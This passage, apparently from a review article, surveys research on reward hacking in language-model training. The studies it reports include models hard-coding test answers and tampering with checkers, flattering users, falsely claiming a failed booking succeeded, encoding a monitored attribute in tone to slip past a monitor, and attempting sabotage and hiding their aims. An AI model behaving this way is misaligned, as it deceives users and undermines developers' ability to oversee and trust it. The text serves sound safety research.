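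Some of the cheating carried over to new tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models problems from HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, along with a few of the tests. Another language model then judged whether each passing solution simply hard-coded the answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share that did rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after imitation and RL. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after imitation and 17% after RL. The models had earlier learned to disable a checker, and here they hard-coded answers instead, so they had learned something broader than one exploit. However, the judge agreed with human annotators only moderately to substantially, and the new tasks, like the earlier ones, involved writing code to pass visible tests.

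### When imitation alone changes behaviour

Fine-tuning can also change how much a model cheats without any RL afterwards. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on a dataset of demonstrations, most of which Khalifa and colleagues describe as hand-picked examples of reward hacking. The tasks were harmless, but the models also misbehaved in other ways. This shows that imitation can spread bad behaviour beyond the tasks in the data. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training data, where cheating is rare and nobody added it on purpose.

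By contrast, Azarbal and colleagues used no cheating demonstrations in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with tests, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the function had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0, so passing it required a special case. When instructed to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, the model special-cased 28% of the time.

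The researchers then drew ten responses to each problem, selected honest ones, filtered out any remaining hacks and checked the result by hand. This left 146 examples, each with the model's reasoning and an honest solution. They removed the instruction to cheat from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the resulting examples. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more than before fine-tuning. When they left the instruction in the training prompts, hacking fell.

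An ideal imitator of those 146 examples would never have cheated on such problems. The indistinguishability argument assumes an advanced imitator that gets close to this ideal, and a small model fine-tuned on 146 examples does not. The filter examined only the final answers, and the small model's cheating probably comes from the reasoning before them. Half of the examples mention the tests, 32% state an intention to pass them and 20% note that one of them is wrong. In some, the model considers a special case before writing the correct function. Fine-tuning makes all of these tokens more probable, including the ones about cheating.

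To see whether this depended on a hidden quirk of GPT-4o-mini's writing, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot before training. The effect therefore depends on how much a model already hacks. The examples may teach a model that rarely hacks to think about it, while teaching one that often hacks to stop short of it. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in.

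The study's main experiment used one type of programming task, and its only other test was a multiple-choice version of that task. Several commenters asked for a run with the reasoning removed, to test directly whether the reasoning caused the result, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat.

Filtering out bad demonstrations does not always work. It worked for Khalifa and colleagues, whose teacher had cheated only occasionally and without being told to, but failed for Azarbal and colleagues, whose teacher wrote even its honest solutions under instructions to cheat.

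## How does the source of the reward shape the loopholes?

In the Countdown experiments, RL made rare cheating routine because every response that passed the test earned a reward. If people had read and rated the answers instead, the model would have gained nothing by disabling the test, but it might have gained from giving a convincing wrong answer. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) survey the field and conclude that RLHF, RLVR and RL from AI feedback differ mainly in "reward semantics rather than algorithmic structure". These methods update the model in much the same way, but their rewards measure different things.

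| Source of the reward | What the model can influence | Error it can exploit | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded text | Only its own predictions | Almost none, because the text is fixed | The writers' mistakes, about as often as they made them |
| Human ratings | What raters read, and sometimes what happens to them | Raters can't check everything and enjoy agreement | Flattery, hidden failures, persuasive mistakes |
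| Learned reward model | The text that the network scores | The raters' biases, plus errors on unfamiliar text | Flattery, padding, strange text that scores well |
| Program | The answer, and sometimes the checker itself | Untested cases, unprotected files | Code that passes without working, altered tests |
| AI judge | The text that the judge reads | Facts the judge can't verify, styles it favours | Text that resembles a sound argument |

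The model makes mistakes at roughly the writers' own rate only when the reward comes from recorded text. With the other four sources, a mistake that earns full reward can become more common until the model makes it every time.

### Human ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it three days later.

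OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several signals already used in RL. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its account an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase in sycophancy came from the ratings.

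Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial measured whether people liked the replies, which is close to what the new reward had trained the model to achieve, so it couldn't show whether the replies they liked were good.

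*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, trained with user ratings as the only reward. Another language model simulated the users. In one task, the assistant tries to book a trip and the booking tool fails, which the user can't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the assistant reported the error. The assistant learned to say the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of travelling.

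In another task, simulated users discussed personal problems such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits, it learned to recognize those users and encouraged them while behaving properly with everyone else. The researchers had given these users backgrounds that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The experiment shows that a model can learn to single people out from such cues, but not how easily it would find them among real users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change.

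### Do raters reward persuasive mistakes?

Paid raters have more time and less at stake than users, but they can also miss errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on raters' approval makes wrong answers more convincing. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. One version learned from a reward model trained on public votes comparing chatbots, and another from a reward model trained on ratings of such arguments. In a programming task, the model earned reward by passing the two simplest tests, which imitated a person's hurried check.

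The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each reading answer and 10 programming students ten minutes to judge each program. RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness. With the public-vote reward, the share of wrong reading answers that people accepted rose from 47% to 70%. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented statistics, quoted selectively and wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people ran.

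A later ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, considerably weakens this result. It reports that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text, and that the reward model never received the story. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward could not favour correct answers, so training could only teach the model to sound right.

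The researchers reran the version with the public-vote reward, using the full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. With the shortened stories, the newer model stayed near chance, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, as the original model's had. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but perhaps not all of the original hacking. The researchers did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which about 30% of problem descriptions had been cut off.

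In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team replies that truncation is common in popular RL software, and that withholding the story imitates real raters, who have no time to read long documents. That fairly describes some supervision, but it means the study tested evaluators who can't see the facts, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF teaches persuasion. Carroll, who also co-led the study of simulated users, still considers the general danger real.

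### Learned reward models

A reward model learns its raters' preferences and applies them to millions of responses that no rater will read. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measured one such preference, for agreeing with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each one, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses got the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts.

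Whether RLHF makes the model more or less sycophantic then depends on the sign of the gap. Suppose a model agrees with the user's mistake 40% of the time, and that $\beta=1$. If every agreeing response scores 0.5 more than every correction, the optimal policy agrees 52% of the time. If it scores 0.5 less, the optimal policy agrees 29% of the time. Similarly, when Shapira and colleagues selected the highest-scoring of several responses, the model became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

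They argue that a bias in a reward model means something different from a bias in a program. A test that favours wrong answers is badly specified, and someone can fix it. But a reward model that favours agreement may accurately summarise what people chose, in which case collecting more of the same ratings would only measure the bias more precisely. They conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, since that person may hold the misconception that an answer repeats.

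### Judging the action or its result

A person can judge the action by rating a piece of advice before anyone follows it, or the result by rating it afterwards.

Williams and colleagues included a case of the second kind, in which simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a pleasant experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to try it. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but it isolates the mechanism well.

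The two rewards can disagree, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a careful reader would score a warning about smoking at 0.8 and encouragement to smoke at 0.3. Users give their ratings later, averaging 0.9 among those who have tried smoking and 0.6 among those who haven't. If 70% of users try it after encouragement and 10% after a warning, encouragement earns an average rating of 0.81 and the warning 0.63. The reader's scores therefore favour the warning, while the later ratings favour encouragement and any change of wording that gets more users to smoke.

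A model rewarded for results can gain by changing the world, including the part that measures the results. If it is rewarded for actions instead, it can gain only by choosing actions that the evaluator approves of or by making bad ones look good. Imitation also rewards actions, by comparing them with recorded ones, and a method called MONA applies the idea to agents by having an overseer approve single steps. The drawback is that evaluators can't reward what they don't understand. For example, a chess teacher who scores each move by her own judgement will mark down a winning sacrifice if she doesn't see why it works.

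Whether a reward is based on an action or its result depends only partly on which of the five sources it comes from. People and AI judges can assess either one. Programs mostly check results, and a test that passes because the agent deleted an assertion gives the same result as one that passes because the code works.

### Programs that check results

Checkers have ordinary software faults. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives as examples a checker that runs only the visible tests and one that accepts printed output as proof that a function works. The harm such faults do in training varies widely.

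Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights on short Python problems with about three tests each. In the main model's runs, 2,821 rewarded programs failed a stricter set of about 105 tests per problem, and nearly half of those had real bugs. But these programs read like honest attempts, the models had made the same mistakes before training, and the share of such programs did not grow over 400 training steps. Models trained on the weak tests ended up only 0.2 percentage points behind models trained on the strict ones.

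*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In its puzzles, a model sees a list of trains, with the eastbound ones marked, and has to give the rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". A simple checker confirms only that the answer sorts the listed trains correctly, so a model can pass by naming every eastbound train. A better checker renames the trains and applies the answer again, so a list of names fails while a real rule still passes.

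Two copies of the same model went through the same RLVR pipeline, with only the checker changed. With the simple checker, a gap between the two scores appeared partway through training and kept widening. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is the clearest evidence that the source of the reward matters, although it comes from a single kind of puzzle.

The two results may differ because listing the trains works on every puzzle, while a bug that passes a weak test for one Python problem is useless on the next. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this idea on a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems. The checker always accepted one wrong answer per problem. Before training, about 13% of accepted responses were wrong. Training reduced that share to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, but it ended at 16% when all 64 problems had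 the same one. In that second case, a higher learning rate raised it by 60 percentage points.

This happens because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Rejecting an answer on one problem makes the model less likely to give it on the others, and accepting it makes the model more likely to. This is only a tendency, since even isolated mistakes spread at very high learning rates. But it fits the larger experiments well, because the Countdown models learned to disable the test, which works on every puzzle.

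A developer may not notice any of this from the training run. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of responses and rewards can be insufficient to distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones that the verifier accepted. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the responses by other means.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

The most worrying evidence about program checks comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a pretrained model about several hacks, through extra training documents or hints in the prompt. One hack ends the program with a success code before any test can fail. Another returns an object that counts as equal to whatever the test expects. The researchers then trained the model with RL on coding environments that they knew were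 vulnerable, taken from Claude's real training.

The model learned to hack, as expected. At about the same point in training, it got worse on every measure of misalignment the researchers used, though the training had not rewarded any of the other behaviour. It cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding its real aims. When they gave it work on the code of a safety research project, it attempted sabotage 12% of the time.

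Ordinary RLHF on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but much of its misbehaviour in agent tasks remained. Preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during RL that hacking was acceptable all worked better. The last of these, called inoculation prompting, cut misalignment by 75% to 90% even though the model still hacked in more than 99% of cases.

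That result suggests that the damage came less from the hack itself than from what the model had learned to associate with it. In most human writing, people who cheat on tests are untrustworthy in other ways. If the instructions permit the hack, it is no longer evidence of bad character. Azarbal and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale, where keeping an instruction to cheat as part of the training prompts led to less cheating later.

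The study shows how far hacking can spread once it starts, but not how often ordinary training starts it, because the researchers supplied the hacks and picked environments where they worked. Zhang adds that the buggy programs in his experiments don't suggest cheating, so rewarding them may not have the same effect. A checker that the model can switch off looks far more dangerous than one that misses bugs, though both are faulty programs.

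### Right answers by the wrong method

Even a perfectly accurate checker can reward something its designers didn't want. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined how leading models solve problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It counted a solution as a hack if it replaced the essential step with guessing, searching or an unsupported formula. The hack rate was 2.2% on textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Depending on the model, hacks accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers marked correct.

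These figures depend on a panel of AI judges that agreed with human experts 75% of the time and missed 39% of the hacks the experts had found. The definition of a hack is also strict. In one example, the task was to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model estimated their size and tried nearby primes until the product matched. Since every number has only one prime factorization, a match proves the answer is right, and many people would call this method sensible.

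Ren and colleagues offer an explanation "without claiming causality". If RL rewards only a matching final answer, guessing and checking always beats giving up, and nothing in the reward favours a derivation. This is plausible, but they did not test it with a training experiment, and some of their data count against it. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, had the highest hack rate of the eleven models. In the GPT and Gemini families, newer versions hacked less. Claude Opus improved over three versions and then got worse. RL on final answers may encourage shortcuts, but weaker models also guess more because they have no better option.

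### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that scores responses according to written instructions. Developers can change its criteria by editing a prompt, without collecting new ratings. It can also read far more than a person can. Pan and colleagues list its known biases, including preferring text like its own and favouring responses because of their position in a list. Li and colleagues cite work in which such judges accepted responses consisting only of stray symbols or a stock opening phrase.

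Some errors are subtler because the judge could find them only by redoing the work. In the study of science problems, one model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The AI judge accepted this, but a human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was $23^2\times1867$. Ren and colleagues conclude that their judge mostly assessed whether the text looked like a derivation, while the experts assessed whether the model had carried one out. RL against such a judge could reward models for appearing to check their work.

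Adding a judge to another source of reward doesn't reliably close the loopholes. Williams and colleagues used AI judges to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation that the judges let through.

### When both runs are RL

Helff and colleagues also tested released models, and those results favour the simple split between imitation and reinforcement learning. The models trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, never listed the trains by name, while GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which were trained with it, regularly did. A forecaster who knew only how the models had been trained would have predicted this.

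The same forecaster would have been wrong about the two controlled runs. Both used RLVR on the same model, but the model trained with the renaming checker ended up more like the models without RLVR than like the model from the other run. Williams and colleagues report similar results in preliminary experiments when they kept the same gameable users but replaced their training algorithm with a variant of expert iteration, in which a model imitates its own best-rated outputs.

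Two training runs that developers both call RL can give a model very different loopholes to exploit. RL that rewards exact agreement with a fixed text leaves almost none, much like SFT on that text. RL on thumbs-up ratings lets the model earn reward through flattery, and RL in an environment where the agent can edit the tests lets it earn reward by tampering with them. To predict which loopholes a model will find, a forecaster needs to know what the evaluator can observe, whether the model can alter the evaluator, and whether one trick works across many tasks.

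Exploiting an evaluator requires some process that favours high scores, and pure imitation of people has none. The RL label is therefore useful for separating a pretrained model from models trained further, but much less useful for comparing today's models, nearly all of which have gone through RL with several sources of reward at once. If reward hacking spreads as it did in Anthropic's experiment, one badly protected environment could affect how the model behaves in all the others.

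## Do longer episodes leave more room for loopholes?

Some exploits need preparation. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests can write weak ones first and get rewarded later, when its program passes them. RL reinforces writing weak tests only if it credits that step with the later reward, so whether the agent learns this exploit depends on the episode horizon.

The horizon is a property of training and is easy to confuse with task length, the number of steps a model takes when somebody uses it. Pretraining scores each predicted token separately, so its horizon is one token, yet a pretrained model can write a coherent essay. Standard RLHF rewards one reply at a time, but people use the model for conversations that last hours. The theory of loopholes concerns the horizon, while most measurements vary the task length. The Reward Hacking Benchmark, for example, strings tasks into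 longer chains.

### A reward at the top of the mountain

The forum writer porby argues that the horizon matters, using the example of a simulated two-legged robot that has to climb a mountain 15 kilometres to the east. One design rewards the robot only for reaching the summit. Another scores every step, down to the position of each toe. The detailed reward is easier to train on and leaves little freedom in how the robot moves. If the summit reward somehow worked, the robot might have learned something quite unlike walking, such as using a flaw in the physics simulation to launch itself across the world.

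Any behaviour that ends in success can earn a sparse, distant reward, so designers can't easily predict which behaviour training will produce. Imitation usually leaves much less freedom because the recordings specify each step. But RL can be just as restrictive, for instance when the reward depends only on whether each token matches a recorded one. Porby therefore thinks the label "RL" matters less than how much room the training process has to search.

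Sparse rewards also limit what RL can learn. Suppose a task takes 40 correct commands in a row. An agent that gets each command right half the time succeeds about once in a trillion attempts, so RL has almost no successes to reinforce. An agent that gets each one right 95% of the time succeeds in 13% of attempts, so a group of 16 attempts will usually include a success. Porby concludes that RL on distant rewards works only when something else supplies a lot of structure, such as a good model of the world. That structure also narrows the solutions training is likely to find.

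Steven Byrnes questioned this in the discussion, asking whether porby was excluding model-based RL, in which a program plans using a model of its environment. Byrnes considers it a central kind of RL. His example was MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. MuZero has enough structure to train well, but nobody could predict its chess strategies from its source code, except that they would probably win. Similarly, nobody could have predicted nuclear weapons from the human brain's learning rules.

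Porby agreed and added that systems like MuZero would be more worrying than RLHF in an open-ended environment because they explore more. In a board game, though, the rules limit the search, so designers can be confident about its scope without knowing which strategies it will find. Another commenter thought that if model-based RL counts as RL, the term is too broad to be useful.

Long episodes have become easier to train on now that pretrained models can sometimes complete long tasks. Developers can train agents on a single reward after hundreds of tool calls, which would have been hopeless from random weights. The pretrained model still influences which solutions training finds, but its training data describes many ways to cheat.

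Porby's example changes two things at once, since the detailed reward arrives more often and is also based on each movement alone. In ordinary RL, an agent that receives a reward at every step can still accept a smaller reward now to get a larger one later. To test whether the horizon matters, an experimenter has to keep the rewards the same and change only how many earlier steps get credit for each one.

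### How MONA shortens the horizon

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe such an experiment. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it is a form of RL with a horizon of one step. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action, such as writing a set of tests.
2. The environment may give an immediate reward, $r^I$.
3. An overseer, which can be a person or a model, estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without observing what happens next. This estimate is the approval, $r^A$.
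4. The update makes the action more or less likely according to $r^I+r^A$ alone. Rewards from later steps affect only the later actions.

Ordinary RL favours the action $a_t$ that maximizes the current reward plus everything expected to follow, while MONA leaves out the sum over later steps:

$$\text{ordinary RL: } r_t+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>t} r_j\Big],\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_t+r^A_t.$$

To implement this, the researchers cut each recorded run into single steps and give them to a standard RL algorithm as separate episodes.

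Suppose an overseer gives thorough tests a score of 0.9 and trivial but correct tests 0.8. The agent's program then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary RL adds the two scores, which gives 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.8 for trivial ones, so it reinforces the trivial tests. MONA uses only the overseer's score, so it reinforces the thorough ones. This works even if the overseer doesn't realize that trivial tests are a trick. But if it gave both kinds 0.9, MONA would not push the agent towards either.

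A MONA agent can still carry out long plans, as long as the overseer can see why each step is useful. But it loses the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as a strategy with at least two steps that are necessary together but insufficient alone. MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step. An agent can still hard-code the expected outputs when it writes its program, and a chatbot can still flatter the user in a single reply. RLHF on single replies already has a one-step horizon, and that evidently doesn't prevent sycophancy.

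### Same rewards, different horizons

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had only two steps per episode.

In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on tests that a function returning a constant would pass. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA model earned less training reward but did better on held-out tests.

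In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. Right decisions earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, so a model that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.4. MONA averaged about that much, while ordinary RL scored higher and almost never triggered the monitor.

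The model trained with ordinary RL had learned to convey nationality through tone. Given two applications identical except for nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and the English applicant's with concern. When the researchers swapped the nationalities but kept the original answers, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

The monitor does not seem to have taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model earned more reward for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before RL. The horizon determined whether the model had a reason to pass the information on, but its use of tone to do so seems to have come from the prior.

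The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, at which point a camera detects the box and ends the episode. But each box earns a reward of 1, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. Episodes last up to 50 steps, and the researchers could set the horizon anywhere from 1 to 50.

With accurate approval and a horizon of one, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at least one horizon still gave good results without the agent blocking the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent started doing so only at longer horizons. This is good evidence that an exploit's length relative to the horizon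 matters, at least in a tiny world where the researchers knew the exploit in advance.

Another experiment started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed that behavior. So MONA both kept the agent from discovering the exploit and stopped reinforcing it when the agent was already using it.

These are the cleanest tests of the horizon's effect, because each comparison uses RL with the same rewards on both sides. They don't show how often long horizons cause trouble in ordinary training. For the programming task, the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, to give RL something to improve. In early versions the model rarely tried to cheat, and ordinary RL produced good behaviour too. RL with a long horizon can reinforce a multi-step exploit only if the model tries one.

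### What a short horizon costs

MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested an overseer that finished each loan application with a frozen copy of the original model and used the result as its approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy's decision, and the use of nationality returned. The horizon was still one step, but the approval reintroduced the later reward.

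An overseer can also reject good actions that it doesn't understand, like the chess teacher who marks down a winning sacrifice. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary RL almost by definition, and they don't recommend it for current systems, where developers can still mostly detect and patch exploits.

But MONA can improve on imitation. Suppose the approval for an action is the reward that an expert would go on to earn after it. The best action is then at least as good as the expert's own, since the agent can always copy the expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses this way at every step does at least as well as the expert overall. They describe imitation as a "0-step" improvement on the expert and MONA as a one-step improvement, while ordinary RL optimizes over the full episode, which puts imitation and RL at two ends of a range.

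The effect of lengthening the horizon is not perfectly smooth. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem where looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91, because the short-sighted choice happens to lead somewhere good. An agent with a short horizon could also complete the first part of an exploit by accident, leaving the rest within its horizon. They therefore don't guarantee that a short horizon prevents long exploits, though they consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for them.

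Independent confirmation is limited so far. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined results DeepMind had released for neural networks trained in the grid world, but did not retrain the networks. In those results, the network trained with ordinary RL hacked 91.5% of the time, while the one trained with MONA never hacked and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

Heath did train new agents with a more realistic overseer, a pair of simple classifiers that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best of these agents never hacked either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. He used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

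### Longer coding tasks

*SpecBench* measures how coding agents perform in use as tasks get longer. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Over roughly 2,000 runs, commercial and open agents passed nearly all the visible tests at every length. They did much worse on the hidden tests, which combine the same features.

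The gap between the two scores grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile (the worst tenth of runs), it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code (28 in the abstract). Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared 0.21). The worst-case gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and reached 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines.

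*SpecBench* calls all of this reward hacking, but much of it looks like honest failure. In a database task, agents often wrote separate code for joining, grouping and filtering tables. Each part passed its own test, but the parts didn't work together in one query, so a program could score 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the hidden ones. Deliberate exploits were rare. In the most striking one, an agent's C compiler didn't compile code but looked up the right outputs for the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. It scored 97% on those tests and zero on the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search program selected whichever version scored highest on the visible tests.

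Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero. If the gap mainly measured skill at finding loopholes, stronger models should probably have had larger gaps. The pattern fits better with weaker models struggling to build large programs whose parts work together.

Longer tasks also had fewer visible tests relative to their size. The short tasks averaged 53 tests for 5,100 lines of code, or about ten per thousand lines, while the long ones averaged 54 for 45,600 lines, or just over one per thousand. We would expect that alone to widen the gap. Adding tests that combined features cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but it widened the gap on the C compiler by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy the larger set.

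A case study suggests that length need not produce a large gap. Claude had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a different and much larger test suite. On the *SpecBench* tests, the compiler's gap was 14.5 points, while the median for autonomous agents on the same task was 55. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which its original test suite did not cover.

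None of these experiments trained a model, so they can't show whether a longer horizon would make the agents cheat more. They do show that developers should trust passing tests less as programs grow, whether the agents are cheating or incompetent.

### How imitators fail on long tasks

Longer episodes also cause problems for imitators. Suppose a model copying an expert has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, and suppose that its first error puts it in unfamiliar situations where it gets every later step wrong too. It will get about 5 steps wrong on average over 100 steps and about 19 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. Ross and Bagnell showed that the errors of behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the task length.

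The standard remedy is online imitation, in which the student acts and the expert gives feedback on the situations the student reaches. For language models this usually means on-policy distillation, where the student writes responses and training favours those the teacher gives a high probability. This is close to RL with the teacher's log-probability as the reward.

*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) questions whether compounding errors explain why online imitation often works better than offline imitation. The researchers trained a model with RL on maths problems, then used SFT to train a copy of the original model on the RL-trained model's outputs. The copy matched the RL-trained model's accuracy, and on-policy distillation gave no further improvement. When the demonstrations came from a much stronger model or from reference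 solutions, SFT fell well short.

They attribute the difference to whether the student can represent what the expert does, and prove that this can matter even when the task has a single step. Suppose an expert solves 99% of problems with an insight beyond the student and 1% by trial and error, which the student could learn. Only one demonstration in a hundred is then useful, however short the answers are. Online imitation avoids this shortage because the teacher can score the student's own trial-and-error solutions, but it helps only if the teacher's scores favour correct answers among those the student can write. With one teacher, a small model's score on competition maths rose from 25.0% to 32.8%, while with another it reached only 27.1%.

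An imitator's errors on a long task differ from loopholes, because imitation doesn't favour errors that score well. But an imitator trained on a short horizon can still copy what its demonstrator learned on a longer one. In the maths experiment, SFT scored one token at a time and still reproduced the performance of a model that had learned from rewards on whole solutions. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy, not cheating, but a faithful copy of the loan model would presumably copy its use of tone as well. A forecaster therefore has to consider the horizons used to train both the demonstrator and the copy.

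## How much does the strength of optimization matter?

A developer can get a pure imitator to exploit a flawed scorer without further training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a program draws $n$ responses to the same prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The model's weights don't change, so it is still a pure imitator. In *SpecBench*, the search program selected in much the same way when it chose a lookup table over a working C compiler.

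Suppose a model exploits the scorer once in 1,000 responses, and the exploit always gets the top score. Best-of-$n$ returns the exploit whenever at least one of the $n$ samples contains it, which happens with probability $1-0.999^n$. This probability is 1.6% with 16 samples and 63% with 1,000.

### What selection costs in KL divergence

To see how far best-of-$n$ moves from the original policy, let $u$ be the fraction of the model's responses that score lower than a given one. For a single sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples, it has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between the two is

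$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

or about 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Beyond small $n$, each doubling adds roughly 0.7 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, selection can move it by at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when the $n$ samples are unlikely to include duplicates, which is usually true of long responses.

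Best-of-$n$ sampling can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely as it was before selection. Best-of-16 is therefore fairly safe against an exploit that appears once in a million responses, however high its score.

### Why more selection can make results worse

Suppose the exploit is worth nothing, and the model's other 999 responses in 1,000 are scored correctly and vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1. The average true reward of the highest-scoring of $n$ samples is then $0.999^n\times\frac{n}{n+1}$. It rises from 0.50 for a single sample to 0.94 for 31 samples, then falls to 0.37 for 1,000, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

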